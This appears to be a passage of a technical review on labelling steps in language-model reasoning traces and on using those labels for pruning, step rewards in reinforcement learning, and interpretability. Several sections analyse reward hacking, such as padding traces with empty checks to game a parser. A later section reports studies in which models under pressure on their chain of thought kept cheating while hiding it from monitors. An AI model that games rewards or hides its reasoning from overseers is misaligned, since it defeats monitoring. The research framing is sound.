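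Xu and colleagues also labelled Qwen's outputs on mid-level competition problems after training. Verification fell from 30.9% to 24.0% of steps, and exploration rose from 23.1% to 32.6%. Removing checks raises the share of every other step type, so the rise in exploration may not be the shift of effort that Xu and colleagues describe. The trees built from these outputs shrank from an average of 15.2 nodes to 11.1. If the number of steps fell in proportion, each output contained about as much exploration as before.

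### When a guess passes for a conclusion

Suppose a trace on 18 × 25 opens with "It should be a bit under 500, maybe 450", and the model then calculates that the answer is 450. If the parser labels the opening as exploration, the cut comes after the calculation, so the calculation stays in the training example.

If the parser mislabels the opening guess as a conclusion, the guess passes the correctness check because it happens to be right. The program then cuts the trace after the first step, and the student trains on an example in which the model guesses and then answers. If the guess had been 460, the same labelling error would have done no harm, because the program ignores incorrect conclusions.

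Lucky guesses are more common on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, which have few possible answers. Long traces also give the parser more chances to mistake an earlier step for the real conclusion. The definition of an answering conclusion in *STOP* adds to this risk, because it can include a step that the model later revises.

The opposite mistake does less harm. If the parser misses the first correct conclusion, the cut falls at a later one, and the student trains on a few unnecessary checks. Someone building such a pipeline could therefore choose to cut late, for example only after the model has stated the answer twice. Asking a model to answer from the cut trace won't reveal the bad cuts, because the model can copy the guess. A better way to find them is to read the traces that lost the largest share of their text.

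### Removing checks from the middle of a trace

Later steps may build on a check in the middle of a trace, so removing it safely requires knowing how the steps are linked. In *Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2026) used the model qwen-turbo to turn each trace into a graph. Each node summarises a piece of reasoning and is either a progress node, which advances the solution, or a review node, which checks, restates or undoes earlier material. Arrows run from each node to the nodes that depend on it.

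The program removes a review node if either of these is true:

- Fewer than two later nodes depend on it, directly or through other nodes.
- It lies in the last tenth of the graph, measured by depth.

The first rule usually keeps checks that find an error, because they lead to a corrected result and then to an answer, which gives them at least two dependants. It removes checks that confirm a result and have no later steps depending on them. Across 3,335 traces, the rules cut the average number of review nodes from 16.8 to 4.5 and the average length from 6,468 tokens to 4,439.

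The method depends on accurate arrows, because a missing arrow can make a useful check look like a dead end. Yuan and colleagues had people check 100 nodes for their type and for whether each held a single step, but they report no check of the arrows. In *ReasoningFlow*, parsers found links much harder to identify than types. The method's parser also got some types wrong. It recognised 85% of the progress nodes, which suggests that it mistook one or two per trace for reviews and put them at risk of deletion.

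The team tested whether pruning removed anything essential by giving DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 1,000 traces and asking for the answers. The model was right 98.95% of the time with full traces, 93.70% with pruned traces and 73.60% with traces truncated to the same length. Pruning with the graph is clearly better than truncation, but it raised the error rate from about 1% to 6%, so it removed or obscured something the model needed in roughly one trace in twenty.

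The final 7B student's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 59.7% to 61.0%, and its average output fell from 8,134 tokens to 4,660. To get these results, the team fine-tuned the student on the pruned traces, trained it to prefer less repetitive solutions, and then used reinforcement learning with a penalty on length. They don't compare this with the same three stages starting from full traces, so it isn't clear how much the pruning contributed.

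### Removing wrong turns

In an earlier study, *Deconstructing Long Chain-of-Thought*, Luo, Song and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of pruning mistakes as well as repetition. They had a language model divide each trace into separate approaches and checks, and group similar ones together. They removed repeated approaches but kept at least one from each group. In a further version, they also removed approaches and steps that contained errors. A language model made small edits so that the remaining text read smoothly.

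The table shows accuracy for the four combinations of student and teacher.

| Student and teacher | Benchmark | Full traces | Repetition removed | Errors removed too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, DeepSeek-R1 | AIME 2024 | 46.7% | 53.3% | 40.0% |
| | MATH-500 | 91.7% | 91.4% | 88.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, QwQ | AIME 2024 | 33.3% | 40.0% | 33.3% |
| | MATH-500 | 85.3% | 87.7% | 84.5% |
| Llama3.1-70B, QwQ | AIME 2024 | 16.7% | 23.3% | 15.0% |
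| | MATH-500 | 65.3% | 69.7% | 62.8% |
| Llama3.1-8B, DeepSeek-R1 | AIME 2024 | 6.7% | 8.3% | 6.7% |
| | MATH-500 | 61.7% | 62.8% | 65.5% |

With the GSM8K results included, removing repetition raised accuracy in 10 of 12 comparisons, and also removing errors then lowered it in 10 of 12. The direction of these changes is more reliable than the individual numbers. Removing only one or two repeated approaches from DeepSeek-R1's traces lowered the 14B model's AIME score to 38.3%, but the score rose to 53.3% when all of them were removed.

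*D-COT* (2026) cites the fall from 53.3% to 40.0% as evidence that filtering training data in advance destroys useful exploration. But both scores come from students trained on filtered data, and the student that scored 53.3% beat the one trained on full traces. The fall is therefore evidence against deleting errors but not against removing repetition.

Luo and colleagues offer two explanations. Deleting errors reduces the variety of approaches in the data, and it breaks passages in which the model makes a mistake and then corrects it. The 18 × 25 trace from the first section shows the second problem. If a program deletes sentences 4 and 5, which contain the wrong multiplication and the total of 430, sentence 6 still reads "But 430 ÷ 25 is 17.2". The student then trains on a trace in which the model rejects a number it never calculated. Deleting sentence 6 as well fixes this but removes the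 example of catching a mistake.

### Does pruning remove useful self-correction?

Many researchers worry that a student trained on clean traces won't learn to recover from its own mistakes. Wei and Kim (2026) give theoretical support for this worry in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, where they treat reasoning as finding a path through a graph. They prove that a model fine-tuned only on shortest correct paths fails to learn how to back out of dead ends efficiently, while reinforcement learning with a reward for the final answer can teach this. Fine-tuning another model on traces from the reinforcement-trained model can also teach it the skill, so the problem is which traces the student sees.

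Removing self-correction entirely can hurt performance. *LoongReflect* (2026) trains agents that search for information over many steps. Removing reflection lowered their average F1 from 46.15 to 30.84, and removing backtracking lowered it to 33.09. Pruning methods remove only some of this behaviour, so these figures don't predict how removing redundant checks would affect performance.

The best evidence on the other side is in *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025). They used a language model to find each candidate answer in a trace, and treated everything after the first one as reflection. Across eight reasoning models and five mathematics benchmarks, over 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and in most cases less than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Reflection used 17% to 48% of the tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy.

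Kang and colleagues also tested whether students learn self-correction from examples of it. For 6,000 problems, they had one trace in which the model corrected a wrong answer and another in which it only confirmed a right one. They trained students on five mixtures, from all confirmations to all corrections. Removing the corrections did no measurable harm at this scale. Across the mixtures, accuracy ranged from 25.6% to 27.3% for Llama3.1-8B and from 43.1% to 44.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, and the chance that a wrong answer was followed by a right one stayed at about 4% to 6%.

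Removing reflection altogether did. In another experiment, Kang and colleagues cut traces at points from the first to the sixth stated answer, and gave every training set the same number of tokens. Students trained on traces cut at the sixth answer scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on traces cut at the first, although they saw only half as many problems. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain. Kang and colleagues suggest that the extra material shows the student more ways to solve each problem. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) found a similar effect in very small models, where learning to check steps improved the steps themselves even with checking switched off at test time.

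This seems to conflict with *STOP*, where cutting traces at the first correct conclusion reduced accuracy only slightly. The difference may come from the student models. Kang and colleagues used traces from other models to train ordinary instruction-following models to reason at length. The students in *STOP* could already do this and trained on their own traces, so they had less to learn from the text after the answer. Keeping that text makes more sense when teaching a model to reason from scratch, but it makes outputs much longer, by about 5,600 tokens per response in Kang and colleagues' experiment.

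Neither study reports much about checks made before the first answer. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues found three times as many checks on intermediate steps as on final answers, and an undetected error in an intermediate step can invalidate everything after it. Yuan and colleagues' pruning removes many of these checks. Their 1.5B student improved on four benchmarks but fell from 30.8% to 26.7% on AIME 2024. The drop might be due to fewer checks, or it might be noise.

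A type label doesn't show which checks are worth keeping. The annotation prompt in *ATTNPO* (2026) defines a check as necessary if it corrects an error or adds essential justification, and as redundant if the reasoning was already right. *LIMOPro* (2025) keeps every step that advances the solution, and removes a check or correction only if a model's confidence in the answer hardly changes without it. Both judge a check after its outcome is known. But the model wrote "Let me check 450" before the result of that check was available, and a student model trained only on successful checks could learn to predict an error every time it checks.

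Fine-tuning can also reduce self-correction without any pruning. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026), a fine-tuned model wrote longer traces than its base model but backtracked less often. A test of pruning therefore needs a second student model trained on the full traces for comparison, as in *STOP*.

It also needs a direct measure of self-correction, because better first answers can hide a decline in that ability. Kang and colleagues measure the chance that the next answer is right when the current one is wrong, which requires only a parser that can find stated answers. The pruning studies by Xu, Yuan, Luo and their colleagues report accuracy and length but not self-correction, so their student models may have become worse at recovering from mistakes while making fewer of them.

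## Rewarding steps during reinforcement learning

When a parser is used to select training data, it labels each trace once, before the student trains on it. In reinforcement learning, the parser scores traces that the model writes during training, so the model can adapt its writing to the scores. Parser errors that would only make a comparison between models noisier can therefore change what a model learns to do.

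### How a step reward enters the update

Most of the methods below build on GRPO, an algorithm in which the model answers the same question several times and learns from how the answers compare. An answer with reward R has the advantage

A = (R − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The update makes the answer's tokens more likely if the advantage A is positive and less likely if it is negative. With an outcome reward alone, R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answers in the group are all right or all wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that question.

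The simplest way to add a step reward is to turn the step labels into one score for the whole trace:

R = w × outcome + (1 − w) × step score

If step scores are combined into a single reward for the whole trace, every token has the same advantage, so a high score also reinforces the trace's bad steps. Placing a reward at the end of each step instead makes a token's advantage the sum of the rewards from that point on, which lets the update treat parts of a trace differently. But the advantage of an early token then includes the reward for every later step, so the model can increase its reward by writing more steps.

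Dividing by the standard deviation means that giving the step score a small weight doesn't keep its influence small when the outcomes are tied. Suppose all eight answers to a question are right, and four of them earn a step bonus of 0.2. Those four get an advantage of +1, and the other four get −1. A bonus of 0.002 would give the same advantages.

### Scoring traces with an outside parser

*SCOPE-RL* trains in two stages, and only the second uses step types. In the first, problems that the model solves in fewer than four of eight attempts come with a chain of sub-questions, whose answers a program has but the model doesn't. Half the reward depends on how many sub-questions the model answers correctly before its first mistake. The model gets the other half only if it answers every sub-question and the original problem correctly.

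In the second stage, GPT-4.1-mini splits each correct trace into steps and labels them. Wrong answers earn nothing. A correct answer earns

reward = U × P × K

U is the share of steps labelled useful. P is the product of four penalties, (1 − 0.05m)(1 − 0.20d)(1 − 0.25v)(1 − 0.40e), where m, d, v and e are the shares of mechanical, redundant, reversion and error steps. K is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5 ln(N + 1)), where N is the number of steps, so it is larger for traces with fewer steps.

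A correct trace of 30 steps, of which 18 are useful, 6 mechanical and 6 redundant, has a reward of 0.60 × 0.95 × 0.37, or 0.21. Without the redundant steps, the reward would be 0.28, mostly because the useful share rises to 75%. The penalties matter much less than their weights suggest. If one useful step became mechanical, the reward would fall by 5.7%, and if it became an error, by 6.8%. The reward therefore depends mainly on which steps the parser labels useful, and routine algebra is not among them.

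### Merging steps into thoughts

*Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (He, Mu et al., 2025) labels steps by correctness and merges neighbouring steps with the same label into longer units called thoughts. If the answer is correct, a language model finds where the trace identifies an earlier error, locates the cause of that error and judges the steps in between. If the answer is wrong, it marks steps as flawed when they reappear in the written solution and treats the rest as uncertain. This mostly requires the language model to follow the trace rather than solve the problem itself.

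In a correct trace, each correct thought ends with a reward of +r and each incorrect one with −r, except that the last thought gets only the outcome reward. In the 18 × 25 example, sentences 1 to 3 form a correct thought, sentences 4 and 5 an incorrect one, and sentences 6 to 10 the last one. If the outcome alone gives an advantage of A, the sums are:

- sentences 6 to 10: A
- sentences 4 and 5: A − r
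- sentences 1 to 3: A − r + r = A

Only the wrong multiplication and the total based on it lose anything. If each sentence had its own reward, sentence 1 would have an advantage of A + 6r, and every further correct sentence would add another r. Merging removes that incentive to write more. Merging also limits the effect of a judge's mistake. If the judge wrongly marked sentence 8 as incorrect, only that sentence's advantage would change, falling by r.

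The size of r grows with the model's success rate on the problem, so the step reward is weakest on hard problems, where the model still needs to experiment. For the same reason, He and colleagues count reflection as correct, so training doesn't discourage it.

### Letting the model mark its own steps

*ProcessThinker* (Wu, Han and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to tag its own steps while it answers questions about videos. The tags mark where steps begin and end, but not their types. Before reinforcement learning, the model learned the format from 19,000 existing traces that a stronger model had rewritten with these tags.

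To score a step, the program has the model continue from that point four times and counts how many continuations reach the right answer. The trace's score is the average over its first six steps. This method doesn't need a parser, but it can require 24 extra continuations per trace.

Because the model places the tags, it also influences the score. Suppose it has a 25% chance of finishing correctly until it makes a key observation, and then always succeeds. If the observation comes in step 4 of 6, the average across steps is (3 × 0.25 + 3 × 1) ÷ 6, or 0.63. With the same reasoning, the model could put everything up to the observation inside the first tag, add five trivial steps, and raise the average to 1.

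A small bonus for using more steps could encourage a model to add extra tags, but Wu and colleagues remove the bonus when a trace fails. When the step score is the only correctness signal, a trace that scores below 0.5 gains nothing from adding tags.

### Rewarding the shape of the trace

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARL*, use neither a parser nor correct answers. Their program converts each step into a vector with a small embedding model and groups similar steps within the trace. Each group stands for a function such as planning or calculation, though the program doesn't name it. Two groups are linked if a step from one directly follows a step from the other. The reward is

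reward = C ÷ 2 + 1 ÷ (1 + L)

C measures how often two groups linked to the same third group are also linked to each other, and L is the average number of links separating two groups. The formula favours small-world networks, which combine tight clusters with short paths. Earlier studies had found such networks more often in accurate reasoning.

If a trace moves from planning to calculation to checking, its three groups form a line, so C is 0, L is 4/3 and the reward is 0.43. Adding a planning sentence after the check links checking back to planning and raises the reward to its maximum of 1, regardless of the sentence's content. Longer traces have more groups, which makes it harder to link every pair this way. The embeddings may also group steps by subject as much as by function, since two calculations about different quantities can look quite different.

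### What the rewards gained

The table gives average accuracy. Each method has its own benchmarks, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Method and model | Before reinforcement learning | Outcome reward only | With the method's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SCOPE-RL*, Qwen3-8B, DAPO-Math problems | 40.5% | 55.8% | 66.4% |
| *SCOPE-RL*, Qwen3-8B, Big-Math problems | 40.5% | 53.6% | 64.8% |
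| He and colleagues, 1.5B model | 48.1% | 49.6% | 50.1% |
| He and colleagues, 7B model | 63.8% | 65.3% | 67.2% |
| *ProcessThinker*, Qwen3-VL-8B | 56.3% | 57.6% | 59.7% |
| *SARL*, Qwen3-4B | 64.5% | 71.7% | 72.2% |
| *SARL*, Qwen3-8B | 63.1% | 71.2% | 70.2% |
| *SARL*, Llama-3.2-3B | 18.7% | 23.3% | 20.7% |

The largest gains in *SCOPE-RL* are weak evidence about step types. On DAPO-Math, the sub-questions had already brought the model to 65.9%, and rewarding typed steps then added 0.5 points. It added 2.4 points on Big-Math, 0.9 with another training algorithm and 1.7 with a 0.6B model. Rewarding typed steps also shortened outputs by 4% to 22%, a clearer benefit than the higher scores.

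Even the small accuracy gain depends on the details of training. Liu and colleagues tried six other ways of training the second stage or the two stages together, such as dropping the penalties or having the judge give one score per trace. All six finished between 58.8% and 64.0%, below the 65.9% that the first stage reached alone. They don't report results for further training from the same starting point with a plain outcome reward. With 128 attempts per problem, the model solved 80.0% of one 15-problem AIME paper after the second stage, down from 93.3% before it. The difference is only two problems, but it is consistent with the model using fewer approaches.

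The main gain for He and colleagues was speed. Their 1.5B model trained on 700 problems, while the outcome-only model needed 4,250 to reach slightly lower accuracy. However, the figure of 700 excludes solutions that the team sampled and judged but discarded because they earned no step reward. The team also didn't compare merged thoughts with separate steps in the main experiments.

*ProcessThinker* did best when the step score replaced the outcome reward. An equal mix of the two reached only 57.9%. Learning the tags had first lowered accuracy to 53.8%, so writing in tagged steps didn't help by itself.

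With Qwen3-4B, *SARL* matched training on correct answers, but so did two other rewards that use no answers and ignore structure, which scored 71.1% and 71.5%. Shorter responses may explain these results. The untrained model's responses to AIME 2025 averaged 7,728 tokens, close to the 8,192-token cap used in training. If the tests used the same cap, many responses were probably cut off before they reached an answer, and any method that shortened them would raise accuracy. With Llama, *SARL* gained less than half as much as training on correct answers did.

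Open-ended tasks have no correct answer to train on. On WildBench, a benchmark of such tasks, *SARL* raised Qwen3-4B's score by 9.1 points, from 29.9 to 39.0, with GPT-4o as the judge. The gain was smaller with two other judges, at 5.3 points with GPT-5.6-sol and 1.8 with Claude-5-sonnet.

### How much noise training tolerates

Research on noisy step labels in training is mostly about labels that mark whether a step is correct. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied labels made by having a model continue the solution from each step, the same basic idea as in *ProcessThinker*. A wrong step gets a good label if the model later corrects it, and a right step gets a bad one if the model fails afterwards. The labels matched human judgements on only 61% to 67% of steps.

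A process reward model trained on these labels had an average F1 of 30.4% at finding errors. F1 rose to 44.3% when a language model first removed continuations that had succeeded by correcting the step. Letting the reward model revise labels that strongly conflicted with its predictions raised F1 to 57.4%.

When choosing among eight answers, the noisy version was correct 71.5% of the time, worse than a single answer generated without sampling (72.7%). The cleaned-up version reached 75.9%, about the same as a majority vote (75.8%). Xie and colleagues didn't use either version in reinforcement learning.

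He and colleagues trained with judges of different strength. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 51.6% with Qwen3-32B as the judge, 51.3% with Qwen3-4B and 51.1% with Gemma-3-12B. Using a weaker judge evidently reduced accuracy only slightly, but outcome-only training also reached 51.1% on the same benchmarks, so there was little gain to lose. A run with shuffled labels would show how much the labels contributed.

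Another approach is to count a step as correct only if two judges accept it. Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, use Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a process reward model this way to find good steps in wrong answers, so that training doesn't penalise the whole trace. If the judges erred independently and each wrongly accepted 20% of bad steps, both would accept only 4%, but if each wrongly rejected 10% of good steps, the pair would reject 19%. Yang and colleagues report better results with both judges than with either alone. They also label a fixed set of traces before training, so the model can't adapt to the judges during a round.

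None of these experiments adds errors to step types and measures the effect on reinforcement learning, but a rough calculation suggests what random errors would do. When two experts checked the parser that Liu and colleagues use for evaluation, it had found 90% of the useful steps and wrongly labeled 15% of the others as useful. Suppose that 60% of the steps in one 30-step trace are useful, and 70% in another. If the parser made independent errors at those rates, it would rank the worse trace higher a little under one time in five. Over thousands of comparisons, updates would still tend to move the model in the right direction, though more slowly.

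Systematic errors don't average out this way. A useful experiment would be to relabel a random 10% of steps in one training run and, in another, the same number of steps that all share a phrase such as "let me double-check". The second run would probably go wrong much sooner.

### How training exploits the parser

Suppose 1% of a model's sentences announce a check that never happens, and the parser labels 90% of them as verification. The parser then mislabels 0.9% of steps this way, which would hardly show up in a reference sample. If training rewards verification and these sentences grow to 30% of the trace, the same 90% rate means 27% of steps are mislabeled. An error rate measured before training therefore doesn't hold afterwards.

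Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and each verification step earns 0.1. Writing "Let me double-check" ten times then earns as much as solving the problem. The table shows four answers to one question. In the last two columns, only correct answers can earn the verification bonus, which is capped at 0.2.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage | Reward with limits | Advantage with limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
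| Right, no checks | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | +0.81 |
| Wrong, ten empty checks | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | −0.99 |
| Right, ten empty checks | 2.0 | +1.41 | 1.2 | +1.17 |
| Wrong, no checks | 0 | −1.41 | 0 | −0.99 |

Without limits, training neither encourages a plain correct answer nor discourages a padded wrong one. The problem is worse on hard questions. If all four answers are wrong, their rewards differ only because of the number of empty checks, so the model learns nothing else from the update.

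Tying the bonus to a correct answer fixes the second row, and the cap stops the model from gaining anything after two checks. However, a padded right answer still scores higher than a plain one. When every answer in a group is right, dividing by the standard deviation restores the bonus to full strength, however low the cap is. Liu and colleagues consider their reward's signal in such groups an advantage, but that signal comes entirely from the parser's labels and the step count.

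Rewarding a share of steps instead of a count further weakens the incentive to pad. If the 30-step trace above gained ten empty checks and the parser labeled them redundant, its reward would fall from 0.21 to 0.14. If the parser labeled them useful, the reward would rise to 0.24. Padding therefore helps only when the parser mislabels it, but a model that samples thousands of traces can find wording that gets empty checks labeled useful.

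Another option is to score a trace by its worst step, so that adding good-looking steps can't raise the score. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which this substantially reduced reward hacking, where a model earns high reward without the intended improvement. The paper still describes reinforcement learning with process reward models as an open problem because of reward hacking. Taking the minimum suits correctness scores better than step types, because a plan isn't worse than a deduction.

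### Auditing with a second parser

A second parser that isn't used in the reward can show whether an improvement reflects more than the first parser's quirks. Liu and colleagues rewarded the model using GPT-4.1-mini's labels and evaluated it using Gemini-3-flash-preview's. By Gemini's labels, the second stage raised the useful share from 60.7% to 64.5% on DAPO-Math, which suggests that the model didn't merely learn GPT-4.1-mini's quirks. However, both parsers used the same definitions and might label the same empty sentences as useful.

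The human checks are also incomplete. The experts agreed well with Gemini (kappa 0.75, versus 0.79 between experts), but they didn't test GPT-4.1-mini, and their 50 traces came from the model before training. In a separate comparison of 200 pairs of correct solutions, three experts preferred the fully trained model's solution to the outcome-only model's 70.5% of the time. This supports the overall result, although the first stage may have contributed to it.

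To test whether the structure reward could be exploited, Wang and colleagues sampled 256 responses to each of 30 AIME problems and picked the one with the highest reward. With the trained model, accuracy was 59.4% when choosing from 32 responses and 60.0% when choosing from all 256, while the average reward of the chosen response rose from 0.71 to 0.82. Accuracy held up but barely improved as the reward increased. At least one response was correct for 80% of the problems, so the highest reward often went to a wrong answer. Reinforcement learning can also optimize the reward much more strongly than picking the best of 256 responses, because each update builds on the last.

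Anyone running such training should repeat the audit throughout, using fresh traces each time. If the first parser labels a growing share of the traces as verification while the second parser's share stays flat, the model is probably learning to exploit the first parser's mistakes. A person should also read some of the highest-scoring traces.

### Penalising what a trace says

Rewards based on the trace can also make it less informative. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) had a language model check a coding agent's reasoning for signs of cheating. When they made the model's verdict part of the reward, mild training pressure helped, but under stronger pressure the agent kept cheating and stopped revealing its intention in the trace. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend against applying strong optimisation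 pressure directly to the chain of thought.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, which Google published on October 13, 2026, describes a similar effect. During a training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

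Rewarding step types is arguably different, because a model that earns a bonus for planning or checking has no reason to hide those steps.

In GRPO, a bonus for traces with a check has the same effect as a penalty of the same size for traces without one, because subtracting the same amount from every reward in a group leaves the advantages unchanged. Either can make traces misleading if the model gains by writing something other than what it is doing. For example, a bonus for checks can produce checks that test nothing, which mislead a reader as much as a missing admission does.

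Some type-based rewards also recreate the conditions of the cheating experiments, where a behaviour helped the model succeed but mentioning it reduced its reward. *SCOPE-RL* penalises reversions, such as "Wait, let me reconsider" after a sound step. Reconsidering can still help the model get the right answer, and the model can't determine in advance whether the earlier step was sound. The easiest way to avoid the penalty may be to reconsider without saying so, or in words that the parser doesn't recognise. The gate on correct answers doesn't prevent this, because the answer is still correct.

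Liu and colleagues don't test for this. One test would be to insert a wrong result into the model's traces before and after training, and record how often the model recovers and how often it writes that it has found a mistake. If it recovered as often after training but no longer wrote that it had found a mistake, the reward would have changed the text of the traces without affecting error recovery.

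## Whether step types reflect the model's computation

A model can write "Let me check" without checking anything, or fix an error without mentioning it. The parser and the human labellers both work only from the text, so agreement between them can't show whether a label matches what the model computed. That evidence has to come from interventions. Researchers have changed a sentence in the trace and measured the effect on the answer, and they have changed the model's internal activations and measured the effect on the text.

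### Resampling a trace from one sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured how much each sentence of a trace affects the final answer. They took one correct and one incorrect trace from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on each of ten MATH benchmark problems that the model solves 25% to 75% of the time. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences. GPT-4o labelled the sentences.

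To score a sentence, they cut the trace just before it and let the model continue 100 times, writing a new sentence in its place. They also let the model continue 100 times with the original sentence kept. The two sets of runs give two distributions of final answers, and the score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them:

importance = Σ p′(a) × ln(p′(a) ÷ p(a))

Here p(a) is the share of runs that end in answer a when the sentence stays, and p′(a) is the share when the model replaces it. The score is 0 if the sentence makes no difference.

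The model often paraphrases the original sentence, which doesn't show what would happen without it. The measure, called *counterfactual importance*, therefore counts only replacements that differ enough in meaning from the original, as judged by a small embedding model.

In a hypothetical example based on the 18 × 25 trace, every run ends in either 450 or one particular wrong answer. Sentence 7 is the plan to take a quarter of 18 and multiply by 100. It scores 0.31 because 90% of runs reach 450 with it, compared with 60% when a different sentence takes its place. Sentence 8, which works out that a quarter of 18 is 4.5, raises the share only from 90% to 92% and scores 0.003. Its score is low, even though the calculation is necessary, because the model will nearly always do it once the plan is in place.

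An older method stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. By that measure, calculations had the largest effect, because the answer appears in them. The method can miss an earlier sentence that led the model to the right answer. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model was heading for 20, based on five digits of four bits each. In sentence 13 it began converting the number to decimal, and the share of runs reaching the right answer, 19, rose sharply. Forcing an answer right after that sentence didn't reveal its effect, because the model hadn't finished the conversion.

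### Which types change the answer

Planning sentences and expressions of uncertainty, which include backtracking, had higher counterfactual importance than calculations and recalled facts. The ranking was similar when the team repeated the experiment with R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the same ten problems. The paper plots the average for each type but doesn't give the exact values.

The score for a single sentence is noisy, and it becomes unreliable when fewer than about ten of the 100 replacements differ in meaning from the original. This happens more often with calculations, because the preceding text largely determines them. But small samples tend to raise a KL divergence, so they would inflate the scores of calculations and can't easily explain why plans scored higher. Averaging over several hundred sentences of a type also removes much of the noise, although the sentences come from only ten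 problems.

The ranking is good evidence that the labels pick out something that affects the answer, but weaker evidence that the type itself matters. When the model replaced an expression of uncertainty, it usually wrote another one, so these sentences may score high because of what the model doubts. The choice of problems also helped differences between types show up, since almost every sentence would score near zero on a problem the model always solves.

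Self-checking sentences scored low on importance. This may be partly because they tend to come in the second half of a trace, when fewer runs can still change course. Even apart from position, a low score doesn't show whether a check was sound or empty, because a sound check of a correct result should leave the answer unchanged, just as an empty one would.

These sentences rank quite differently on a second measure in the same paper, which is based on attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. Attention runs through many parallel units called heads. Bogdan and colleagues found that some heads concentrate on a few earlier sentences, and that these heads attend most to planning, uncertainty and self-checking sentences. Later text evidently draws on the checks, even if the answer seldom changes.

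It is less clear how much those heads matter. Disabling 512 of the model's 1,920 heads cut accuracy from 64% to 28% when the team chose the most concentrated heads, and to 37% when it chose mostly other heads from the same layers. With 256 heads disabled, the two conditions differed by only 4 points, well within the margins of error.

### Reading a type from the activations

Bogdan and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict a sentence's type from the model's last-layer activations, averaged over the sentence. On traces not used in training, the probe had a macro-F1 of 0.71 and correctly classified 79% of the uncertainty sentences and about two-thirds of the self-checks.

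A probe could reach 0.71 by detecting phrases such as "Wait" and "Let me verify". The activations carry information about the words the model is reading and writing, and the small BERT taggers described earlier show that words alone are a good guide to type. The appendix that describes the probe includes no comparison with a classifier trained on the text, so it isn't clear whether the activations contain anything about a sentence's function that its wording doesn't.

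### Steering a model with labelled steps

A stronger test is to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. Venhoff and colleagues did this with three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. Their procedure turns a set of labelled steps into a *steering vector*, a direction in the model's activations that they can add or subtract while it writes:

1. The model answers 500 reasoning tasks, and GPT-4o labels the steps.
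2. For each step of the chosen type, the team records the activations on up to ten tokens, starting with the token just before the step, where the model "decides" what comes next.
3. They average these activations and subtract the average over the whole dataset.
4. They rescale the result to a standard length, so that vectors for different types are equally strong.
5. They estimate at which layer the vector most affects the next token, and use that layer. They leave out early layers where the vector mostly matches particular words.

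They then tested the vectors on 50 new tasks. Adding the backtracking vector increased the share of tokens in backtracking steps, and subtracting it reduced that share. The vectors for uncertainty and for testing examples worked the same way. As with *Thought Anchors*, the sizes of these effects appear only in a chart.

So the labels correspond to something in the model that helps produce the labelled text, which the probe couldn't establish. But GPT-4o supplied the labels for the vectors and also labelled the steered outputs. If it treats any sentence that opens with "Wait" as backtracking, a vector that makes the model write "Wait" more often will look like a backtracking vector. *ReasonOps* showed that such openings rarely mark an abandoned strategy. If steering towards backtracking made the models reconsider, and didn't only change how they write, one would expect it to help them escape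 from wrong approaches, but the evaluation doesn't measure this.

### What mislabelled steps do to the vector

Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o produced some false positives and false negatives. Their effect on the vector is easy to work out. Let π be the parser's precision for the type. Before rescaling, the vector is approximately

u = π × v + (1 − π) × f

where v is the vector that perfect labels would give, and f is the average activation of the wrongly included steps minus the average over the whole dataset.

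If the wrongly included steps are a random mixture, f is close to zero, so at 70% precision the vector keeps its direction but loses 30% of its length. Rescaling restores the length but enlarges any sampling noise by the same factor, which most affects rare types with few labelled examples.

Labelling errors do more damage when most of them come from one other type. Suppose the parser confuses backtracking with uncertainty, and the true vectors for the two are equally long and at right angles. The backtracking vector is then off by 6 degrees at 90% precision, 23 degrees at 70%, and 45 degrees at 50%, which is halfway between the two types. Adding the vector at that point would increase both behaviours, and rescaling can't correct its direction. Venhoff and colleagues found a moderate similarity between their backtracking and uncertainty vectors. They attribute it to models expressing doubt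 before they change course, which is plausible, but labelling errors would produce the same pattern.

Missed steps do less harm, because the labeled steps are compared with the average over the whole dataset, which stays the same however many examples the parser misses. The exception is when the parser misses a particular kind of example. If it finds only the backtracking that opens with a stock phrase, the vector will represent that phrasing, and the researcher won't be able to tell from the steering results.

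### Links in the text and links in the computation

Types are only part of what a parser extracts. Some parsers also record which earlier steps each step draws on, and Lee and colleagues tested whether those links match causal dependence inside the model. They used the QwQ-32B traces on AIME problems from *ReasoningFlow* and a masking method from *Thought Anchors*. For each pair of steps:

1. They recorded the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of the later step.
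2. They blocked its attention to the earlier step and computed the probabilities again.
3. They scored the dependence by how much the probabilities changed, averaged over the later step's tokens.

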